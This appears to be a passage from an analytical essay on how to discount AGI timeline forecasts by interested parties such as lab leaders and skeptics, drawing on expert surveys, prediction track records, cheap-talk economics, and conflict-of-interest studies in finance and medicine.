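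*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that divides the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and has several copies of a model vote on each one. If each copy independently made a mistake once in 1,000 moves, one copy would have practically no chance of solving the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. A majority of five copies would be wrong only about once in 100 million moves, so it would solve the puzzle about 99 percent of the time. The actual system used a different voting rule and completed the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

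Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, argued that AGI should be able to carry out a simple algorithm reliably, and that models which need to write code to do so show the value of combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Both are defensible positions about what AGI should be, but they don't show that systems built around LLMs can't reach it, because those systems can include the code. Apple's researchers found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but the evidence does not support their suggestion of a fundamental barrier.

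### The charge of sour grapes

Apple's paper appeared just before the company's annual developer conference, and VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* noted that the timing added to its impact. A Bloomberg Opinion column, *Apple Greets Developers at WWDC as an AI Spoilsport*, acknowledged that the timing could be a coincidence. The newsletter Everyday AI asked whether the study was "weaponized" marketing to hide how far behind Apple was. In TechTarget's *Apple AI paper likely self-serving but has some merit*, David Nicholson of the advisory firm Futurum Group called the discussion "purely in Apple's interest", though he thought it had some merit.

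The evidence for this motive is mostly the date and Apple's weak position. Several of the same researchers had published a similar critique in October 2024, which showed that small changes to the wording of school math problems could mislead LLMs. They were evidently pursuing a line of research, although Apple was already behind by then. Apple also needed good LLMs from other companies, so its products would have suffered if LLMs had stopped improving. It had added ChatGPT to Siri in 2024, and in January 2026 it chose Google's Gemini as the basis for a new version.

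Lawsen checked the river-crossing puzzle and found that six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. That result holds even if Apple timed the paper to distract from Siri, and even though Lawsen's comment was a joke. Some critics dismissed the paper because its first author was an intern, which Marcus rightly called an ad hominem argument. Suspicion of Apple was a good reason to examine the experiment closely, but once other researchers had repeated it, Apple's motives had no bearing on the findings.

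### Universities and the memory of AI winters

Academics can gain standing from a forecast even when they have no financial stake in the outcome. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has no rival model to sell, but he has argued for decades that neural networks generalize poorly. More than 150,000 people read his post about the Apple paper, the most in his newsletter's history.

Universities also compete with companies that vastly outspend them. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index*. In 2023 a US government task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on shared computing for researchers, about what Anthropic took in every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026. A university will find it much easier to justify a ten-year program on another method if LLMs are a dead end than if companies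 are about to reach AGI by making them larger.

But academics can also use a short timeline to raise money, because it strengthens the case for research on AI safety and for public computing that would let universities examine the most powerful models. The financial incentive therefore depends on what a researcher studies. Those who work on the risks of advanced AI may gain if funders think AGI is near, whereas doubts about that benefit those who work on alternatives to LLMs.

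Kristian Kersting, a skeptical professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield (*Startups and academics clash*, 2025) that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", and that their warnings made the public dependent on them. He said he doubted AGI because of the diversity and quality of human intelligence, which he thought computers would take a long time to match, if they ever did. He was more worried about existing harms such as discrimination. Kersting's field competes with the companies he criticized, but nothing in his remarks suggests that grants influenced his forecast.

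There is better evidence that fear of losing money and standing has affected how researchers talk in public. At a 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that expectations were too high and could lead to disaster. He imagined funders withdrawing and researchers hurriedly renaming their projects. Much of this came true within a few years. John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* in 2005 that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of seeming like wild-eyed dreamers. These cases support Baum's account of how doubt can protect a field.

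They are evidence of how cautiously researchers spoke in public and which terms they used, though, not of their timelines. A researcher may avoid mentioning human-level AI in a grant application and still expect it within 20 years. To show that funding shaped a forecast, we would need a researcher whose estimate changed when their funding did, or a difference in forecasts between people who lived through the funding cuts and equally expert colleagues who did not. There is no obvious pattern among the most famous researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both worked on neural networks through the slump of the late 1980s, but Hinton now fears that AI will soon surpass people, while LeCun thinks LLMs never will.

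Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, offered Barfield another explanation for the gap between universities and companies. People who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join a company that is spending heavily on them, while those who are less impressed are more likely to stay in academia. Professors would then have longer timelines than company researchers even if nobody had adjusted a forecast to please a funder.

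## What surveys and track records show

Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation assumes that company researchers and professors give different forecasts. Recent surveys have found little sign of a difference, though they included too few people in industry to rule one out.

### Forecasts by employer

Skeptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2025) reports 475 responses, 67 percent from people who worked mainly in academia and 19 percent from corporate researchers. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76 percent thought scaling up LLMs was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, but the question covered current AI approaches in general. It also didn't ask about dates, so a researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could give the same answer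 as one who expected it to take a century.

The 76 percent figure may be based on far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The total also doesn't show how company researchers answered. If they made up 19 percent of those who answered, a total of 76 percent could mean that they were as doubtful as everyone else, or that none of them had doubts and 94 percent of the others did.

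Tech Brew (2025) reports that in another 2025 survey, 51 percent of researchers said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI. This need not contradict the previous survey, because a person can believe both that AGI is inevitable and that current methods won't produce it, as LeCun roughly does about human-level AI.

The largest surveys that ask for dates come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the answers of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. The 2023 group gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 group's date. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50 percent date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same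 event, so wording seems to have moved the forecast by 69 years.

Grace and colleagues publish no separate timelines for industry and academia. They checked whether characteristics such as employer and citations were associated with views on when AI would arrive or how it would turn out, and found no significant association for most. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving a median 12.75 percent chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 10 percent for academics. Both groups put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent. Education mattered more for timing, since people who took their first degree in Asia expected AI to arrive 11 years sooner than the rest. Industry researchers were also less likely to take part, and were 61 percent as common among respondents as among people who did not respond.

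The best evidence on whether experts' views vary by employer comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the panel's 339 experts into computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. About 20 would have done so by chance if the groups had held identical views. The excess is hard to interpret because many of the comparisons reuse the same people's answers to related questions. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the groups do not differ systematically, and they question the popular idea that employees of AI companies are more optimistic about progress.

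That conclusion is reasonable for large differences, but the panel could easily miss a moderate one. It recruited 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on its list, or 3.5 percent, compared with 8.5 percent of the computer scientists on its list. With about 60 people in each group, a standard test would reliably detect a difference only if the industry professional forecast faster progress than the computer scientist in roughly 64 percent of random pairings.

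"Industry" also combines people with opposite stakes. An engineer at Anthropic gains if investors expect AGI soon, while an engineer at a startup building an alternative to LLMs gains if investors think LLMs will stall. If both skewed their forecasts to suit their employers, the industry average could still match the academic average.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of the research on AI risk, helped fund both the panel and the AI Impacts surveys. This funding counts as an interest by the same standard that applies to companies. But people who want governments to act quickly on AI risk would presumably prefer shorter timelines than these surveys found.

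### The panel and the laboratory leaders

The gap between the panel and the heads of the leading laboratories is much wider. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's January 2025 prediction of systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman's statement that month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. They summarize the leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, though they also quote Demis Hassabis, who said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years.

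The average panelist gave a 23 percent chance that 2030 would most resemble the paper's "rapid" scenario, which is closest to the leaders' claims, and a 28 percent chance that progress would nearly stop. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objects that the question offered only three scenarios. The question also asked which scenario the panelists would choose in 2030, so respondents had to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

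Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's first forecasts of when AGI will arrive, collected in its eighth wave between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

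The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the medians gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, three decades later than Amodei's forecast, although his set no limit on cost and didn't require a panel to agree.

The panel also includes superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They make a useful comparison because the organizers chose them for their accuracy rather than for any connection with AI. Their median date, on the same condition, was 2047. The superforecasters, who have less to gain from the answer, were much closer to the experts than to the laboratory leaders.

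### Why a gap does not show bias

Older studies found large differences between groups. But in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like older predictions that had already failed. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. The predictions came from a collection assembled by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

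AI Impacts later sorted MIRI's collection by profession. The median prediction from people who worked on AGI was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least 60 years between the least optimistic. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* looks only at predictions made since 2000 and finds that the groups' medians span 70 years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey in which groups that worked on AGI also had the shortest timelines.

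Most of these predictions came before investors put a lot of money into AGI, which means large fortunes can't explain the gap. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts considers it likely that optimists choose to work on AGI, but says greater expertise is hard to rule out as a cause.

Selection alone can produce a large gap between the forecasts of AI laboratory employees and those of other researchers, even if nobody changes an opinion or gains anything by holding it. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers expect AGI in 10 years and half expect it in 40. If 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second join AI laboratories, the laboratories will employ 300 people with short timelines and 100 with long ones. Their average forecast will be 17.5 years, while the average among the other researchers will be 30 years.

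The groups may also know different things. Laboratory employees use models that the public hasn't seen, and they watch AI do programming, the kind of work it does best. A hospital researcher or an economist may know more about the obstacles outside software. Each group could draw a sensible conclusion from its own experience and still disagree with the other. They may also be predicting different events, and even two descriptions of nearly the same event can produce answers 69 years apart.

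Following the same people as they change jobs would help to separate these explanations. For example, a survey could ask 200 academics for their timelines every year, and 50 of them might later join AI laboratories. If those 50 already had shorter timelines before they moved, selection explains at least part of the gap. If their timelines then shorten by six years while those of the academics who stayed shorten by two, the new job probably explains the other four. The comparison with those who stayed is necessary because progress in AI can shift everyone's timelines in the meantime. Changes in stance at Microsoft, Meta and Mistral have no such comparison group.

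Even then, the four years could come from inside knowledge, persuasive colleagues or the wish to believe in one's employer. Researchers could learn more from employees who sell their shares but keep their jobs, because their financial stake falls while their knowledge stays the same. They could also pay a random half of respondents for accuracy and the rest a flat fee. If the half paid for accuracy gave less convenient forecasts, some of the others were probably posturing. But this comparison wouldn't reveal a bias in what people sincerely believe.

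Some surveys have followed the same people over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted participants from a 2016 survey. Their combined forecast for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters about AI's likely impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A study of job changes would need many more industry professionals than the 57 on the institute's panel, because if a tenth of them changed employers in a year, there would be only about six people to study.

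### How the panels' forecasts have turned out

Panels can agree and still be wrong, so their track records matter. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, as the institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

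Mathematics also surprised the newer panel. In 2025 its median expert gave a 20 percent chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions of which mathematicians had solved one. That is about 4 percent a year if spread evenly over the period. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve such a problem.

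A 20 percent forecast is not refuted when the event happens, and a quarter of the panelists had put the chance at 50 percent or more. In their written explanations, many of the more confident panelists cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. Less confident panelists tended to ignore or dismiss such announcements. Hassabis had an obvious interest in making the claim, but the panelists who took it seriously made more accurate forecasts, even though a different company published the solution.

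Progress in programming has also been fast. In the spring 2026 wave, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The median expert didn't expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, while the median superforecaster expected them in 2028.

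People who expect AGI soon did better in a survey that asked for predictions about 2025. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the respondents underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. This is a good record for one year, but it shows only that they could predict benchmark scores in the near term. They could still be wrong about how those scores lead to AGI.

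### Ten predictions by people with a stake

The ten predictions below meet fixed criteria. Each speaker gains money or professional standing if others share their view, and each said publicly between 2022 and 2025 what AI would or would not do. By December 5, 2026, either the deadline had passed or AI had already done the thing in question, which settled the prediction early. Including predictions settled early favors the optimists, because it adds their successes and the skeptics' failures while leaving out predictions that are still open. Arvind Krishna gave no deadline, but he was answering a prediction that had one. No speaker appears more than twice, and five predictions come from optimists and five from skeptics.

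| Speaker and date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Skeptics** | | |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text won't find out that pushing a table moves the object on it: "it's never gonna learn about this" | Wrong |
| Yann LeCun, 2024 | "No", in reply to Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Right |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | Right |
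| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | AI agents will be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable" | Unclear |
| Arvind Krishna, March 2025 | "more like 20-30% of the code could get written by AI" | Unclear |
| **Optimists** | | |
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | AI that seems, over an hour's conversation, "like a generally well educated human" could arrive "in two or three years" | Right |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI is increasingly likely to "superset the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025" | Wrong |
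| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change companies' output | Unclear |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "in three to six months" AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | Right |

LeCun's error is the clearest. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would fail because no text explained what happens to an object on a moving table. Within about a year, language models could answer the question correctly. His claim was that the information was missing from text altogether, so the correct answers count against it even if, as he could reply, they don't show understanding.

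Whether Amodei's prediction about code came true depends on whose code he meant. In the spring of 2025, Google and Microsoft each said that AI wrote around 30 percent of their new code, or a little less, and the industry had not reached 90 percent by September. One member of the expert panel called the forecast "a fantastic dud". Amodei said that October that it had come true within Anthropic, but he hadn't limited it to Anthropic in March. Krishna, who rejected the forecast, gave no date for his own figure, so its accuracy depends on when it is checked. It was much closer than Amodei's in September 2025, but it was far too low for the leading laboratories by December 2026, when AI wrote most of their code.

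Neither of the two predictions about agents in 2025 was specific enough to check. Programmers were using agents heavily by the end of the year, which supports Altman's prediction, but agents still failed most of the longer customer service tasks in Salesforce's test, which supports Marcus's. Altman also said only "may," so his prediction would have been hard to prove wrong. Amodei's "could" makes his 2023 prediction somewhat hard to prove wrong too, though by August 2026 models could easily hold an hour's educated conversation in text.

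All three clear errors fit the speaker's interests. LeCun underestimated a rival method, and Musk and Amodei expected too much too soon from the kind of AI their companies sell. But the form of the predictions nearly guaranteed this pattern, because a prediction that AI will do something by a certain date can be wrong only by being too optimistic, and a prediction that it never will can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. Even if errors were equally likely to go either way, all three would fit the speakers' interests one time in eight.

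Numerical forecasts are more revealing because they can be too high or too low. The people who expected human-level AI by 2030 underestimated AI revenue, whereas people who exaggerate the industry's prospects would be expected to overestimate it. However, these forecasters were answering a survey, and most of them held no shares in AI companies.

A small set of well-known quotations is very weak evidence about either side. Anyone choosing them in 2026 already knows how they turned out, and a different selection could easily change the result. Replacing Musk's forecast with Hassabis's, for example, would give the optimists one fewer error, because nobody can judge Hassabis's forecast wrong before the 2030s. Famous predictions also tend to be the boldest, so the set probably makes both sides look more extreme than they usually are.

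The most direct disagreement between LeCun and Amodei is still unresolved. In January 2025, Amodei forecast human-level AI for 2026 or 2027. Two months later, LeCun said "it's not going to happen within the next two years". LeCun's prediction runs until March 2027 and Amodei's until the end of that year, so both would be right if human-level AI first appeared between those dates.

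## How to discount an interested forecast

Nobody can settle the disagreement between LeCun and Amodei before 2027, but investors and legislators have to decide now how much weight to give each man's forecast. Both men gain if people believe them, so a sensible listener will discount what they say. It is harder to decide how large the discount should be and which parts of a forecast it should apply to.

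### A person's word and a person's argument

When LeCun says LLMs are a dead end, a listener who knows little about AI has to rely on his expertise and honesty. His stake in AMI Labs is relevant because it gives him a reason to say this whether or not it is true. His argument that an LLM's errors accumulate doesn't depend on his honesty. Anyone who wants to reject it has to find a faulty premise, such as the assumption that models never recover from a mistake.

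The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of its origin. It would be a fallacy to conclude that AGI is near because LeCun profits from doubts about LLMs, or that it is far off because Anthropic needs investors. A person's motive can mean that their forecast provides almost no evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast evidence for the opposite view. That would require the person to be more likely to say "far" when AGI is near than when it is far, and few forecasters are likely to do that.

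A speaker's motives matter when the listener has to take an argument's premises on trust. Outsiders can't read Safe Superintelligence's research or test Anthropic's unreleased models, so any argument that relies on them also relies on the speaker's word. An interested speaker can also choose which arguments to mention. A founder might give five good reasons to think LLMs will stall and leave out six good reasons to think they won't. Those five reasons still deserve an answer, but a listener who has heard only the founder should look for the opposing case.

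### How much an adviser with a stake can convey

Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from someone who wants to mislead them slightly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a sender who knows something a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender faces no penalty for lying, but the receiver knows what the sender wants.

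Suppose an adviser knows how many years remain until AGI, while a listener knows only that every wait from 0 to 40 years is equally likely. The listener wants an accurate estimate, but the adviser wants that estimate to be two years too high, perhaps to delay a regulation. If the adviser added two years to the true figure, the listener would subtract them. The adviser would then add more, the listener would subtract more, and soon the listener would learn nothing from exact figures.

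The two can still communicate roughly. In the most informative stable outcome, the adviser reveals only whether the wait is under about 5 years, between about 5 and 19 years, or between about 19 and 40 years. At each boundary the adviser is indifferent between the two neighboring messages, so the adviser has no reason to lie about which range is correct. The ranges are about 5, 13 and 21 years wide, so the message becomes vaguer in the direction the adviser prefers. If the adviser wanted to add ten years or more, the listener would learn nothing from any message.

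Crawford and Sobel's general result is that communication improves as the two sides' interests become more alike. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the extreme cases, in which a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything and one whose interests are directly opposed can reveal nothing useful. Most people in the AI debate fall in between. Amodei, for example, wants investors to be optimistic, but he would also lose if they built data centers for customers who never arrived.

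The assumption that people can lie without consequence is itself extreme. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify whatever they disclose. In that situation, a company's silence suggests a bad result, since it would normally publish a good one. A predicted date for AGI is close to a claim people can lie about without consequence, because nobody can check it for years. A benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce is close to a claim others can verify, so listeners should discount it much less.

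A biased adviser's recommendation can be very informative when it goes against the bias. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modeled how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the model to foreign policy and argued that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can warn a leader in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If a general who nearly always favors military action advises against it, the plan is probably very bad.

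Calvert also found that a rational person should sometimes seek out advisers who share their leanings, because advice is useful only when it might change a decision. An investor who already leans toward funding LLMs will learn little from LeCun's objections because they were predictable. If an executive at an LLM company advised the same investor to stay out, that advice might be very useful.

The people with the largest stakes are often the best informed, so ignoring them means losing useful information. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should replace the informed adviser.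 Applied to AI, this means someone who has used unreleased models may be worth hearing despite a moderate stake, but a large enough stake can cancel the advantage.

### A worked example

The likelihood ratio measures how far a statement should move a listener. It is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. The listener multiplies their starting odds by this ratio to get their new odds. The probabilities below are invented, and the listener starts with even odds that AGI is near or far.

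| Statement | Probability if AGI is far | Probability if AGI is near | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested skeptic says "far" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 in favor of far | 54% far |
| Disinterested expert says "far" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 in favor of far | 75% far |
| Interested skeptic says "near" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 in favor of near | 80% near |
| Interested executive says "near" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.19 in favor of near | 54% near |

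The interested skeptic is a poor guide because they say "far" almost as often when AGI is near (80 percent of the time) as when it is far (95 percent). Hearing "far" from the skeptic therefore raises a listener's confidence that AGI is far only from 50 to 54 percent, while hearing it from the disinterested expert raises it to 75 percent. A listener who always agreed with the skeptic would be right 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one who always agreed with the expert.

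The skeptic's rare admission that AGI is near is much stronger evidence, because the skeptic would almost never make it if AGI were far. It is still weaker evidence than the same statement from the disinterested expert, who says "near" with probability 0.70 when AGI is near and 0.10 when it is far, a ratio of 7. People are more informative than usual when they speak against their interest, but not necessarily more informative than someone with no interest.

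If the interested skeptic says "far" and the interested executive says "near", the two ratios cancel and the listener is back at 50 percent. They cancel only because the example gives both speakers the same probabilities, and real interests rarely match that closely. Suppose the executive has seen unreleased models and says "near" with probability 0.97 when AGI is near and 0.60 when it is far. After hearing both speakers, the listener should be about 58 percent confident that AGI is near. But if the executive has so much money at stake that the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, hearing "near" provides almost no evidence, and the listener should end up about 53 percent confident that AGI is far.

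The number of speakers also matters, but less when their opinions aren't independent. Ten interested skeptics who formed their opinions independently would move the listener from 50 to about 85 percent, but if nine of them were repeating the tenth, together they would deserve little more weight than one. Founders, investors and executives read the same papers and talk to each other, so ten of them who agree should count for more than one independent opinion but less than ten.

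A real debate also has more than two possible outcomes. Someone can think that AGI is far off with LLMs but near with another method, as LeCun more or less does. Someone who changes their mind may just go quiet. The useful habit from the example is to ask what the speaker would have said if the opposite were true. A listener who can't imagine LeCun or Amodei saying anything different has assigned their statements a likelihood ratio close to 1.

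### What finance and medicine show about the size of the discount

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI executives, but researchers in finance and medicine have measured how conflicts of interest affect advice. Stock recommendations are one example. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale for a fee. The bank's analysts then tell investors whether to buy the shares. They have a reason to rate the shares favorably, since the company may hire the bank again.

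Michaely and Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* examined 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. In the year after each offering, analysts made 214 new "buy" recommendations, 112 from the lead underwriter and 102 from other firms. A year after the recommendations, the shares that underwriters recommended had trailed those of similar-sized companies by an average of 5.3 percentage points, while the shares that other firms recommended were ahead by 13.1.

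Poor analysis doesn't explain the gap, because 12 of 14 large brokers did better when they recommended other banks' clients than when they recommended their own. Underwriters should have had the advantage, because they inspect a company's finances before the sale, but in this case their inside knowledge did not make up for the conflict of interest. Once Michaely and Womack accounted for whether an independent analyst had recommended a company, the underwriter's recommendation added nothing detectable to a prediction of its returns over two years.

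Investors discounted the underwriters' advice, but not enough. Share prices rose 2.7 percent around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4 percent around anyone else's. That 1.7-point difference could have been due to chance, and it was only about a tenth of the 18.4-point gap between the two groups a year later.

Michaely and Womack could not fully determine whether the underwriters were insincere. The bank that wins the job may be the one that sincerely values the company most highly, and its analysts may then become attached to their own project. They described the results to 31 finance professionals and asked which explanation was more convincing. Of the 26 who replied, 23 blamed strategic behavior, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, even though that answer reflected badly on their own profession. But the investor's loss was the same either way. A discount for interest therefore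 applies equally whether or not an executive believes the forecast.

In medicine the effect is smaller but well documented. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that a product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. They did as well as other studies on standard checks for bias, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists subtler ways a sponsor can influence a result, such as framing the question, reporting only the favorable findings and putting "spin" on the conclusions.

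The 27 percent figure doesn't translate directly into a discount. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies report success for 70 percent of the drugs that work and 30 percent of those that don't. After a favorable independent study, a doctor should be 70 percent confident that the drug works. If sponsorship raises both success rates by 27 percent, to about 89 and 38 percent, the ratio between them doesn't change and the doctor should still be 70 percent confident. But if the same number of extra successes all come from drugs that don't work, the success rate for those drugs rises from 30 to 57 percent and the doctor should be only 55 percent confident. To discount an interested forecast, a reader therefore needs to know how often interested people make a convenient claim when it is false, not just that they make it more often overall.

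Cochrane also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. This suggests reading an interested party's data and treating its summary with more caution. For example, the results of Apple's puzzle experiments mostly held up under other researchers' scrutiny, but the suggestion of a fundamental barrier did not.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Disclosure is a popular remedy. Reporters usually mention that LeCun runs a company that sells the alternative to LLMs, and one might expect readers to adjust for this. In the experiment, 147 students played a game with jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned money for guessing its value accurately. The others, the advisers, examined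 the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for the estimators. In one version, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other versions, they earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

The jars contained $18.16 on average. The figures come from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

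| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4. The gap between advice and estimates grew by only about $2.50, so the estimators did not correct for all of the extra exaggeration. The average estimate in the last column is very accurate only because large errors in both directions canceled out. Individual estimators did worse than in either of the other versions and earned less.

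*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons why advisers exaggerate after disclosing an incentive. Some expect the listener to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate. Others feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,137 when nobody disclosed their incentive and $255,394 when they had to write it out by hand.

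People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population after showing them a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. They warned some students that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings made no significant difference. A reader who wants an independent opinion about when AGI will arrive should therefore write down a date before looking at anyone else's.

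Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on whether disclosure works. They argue that disclosure appears most effective in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. It is usually unclear whether a real adviser is lying, and many are sincere.

These findings apply only roughly to forecasts of AGI. Analysts made hundreds of comparable recommendations, and stock prices showed within a year or two how each had turned out. Forecasters of AGI make few predictions, define the term differently and may wait decades for an answer. An underwriter also has an incentive to bias forecasts in only one direction, while a company like Nvidia wants its customers to expect AGI and its regulators to stay calm. The studies support a substantial discount and suggest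 that most people who think they are discounting enough are not, but they can't be used to calculate an exact discount for Amodei's confidence or LeCun's.

### Evidence that costs more than words

A listener can give more weight to statements and actions that would have harmed a speaker who didn't believe the forecast. Views that people hold against their own interests usually deserve the most weight, followed by specific claims in securities filings, large spending and public bets.

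An Anthropic researcher who had joined the company for its reputation on safety resigned in 2026, while lawyers were preparing its stock market listing. He warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Someone who thought the danger was a marketing story would have had good reason to stay. Among the skeptics, LeCun kept criticizing LLMs when this was awkward for Meta, and Chollet praised an OpenAI model just before he founded a rival company. Each man acted against his own interest or his employer's, which is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right. The researcher's resignation also concerned the danger of AI more than the date of AGI.

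Securities filings look like a stronger source than interviews because companies are legally liable for what they put in them. Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on October 26, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI argued that Anthropic had for years been able to make such warnings at little risk to itself, and had even benefited from them as branding, but that in a prospectus they become legal representations about what management believes could go wrong.

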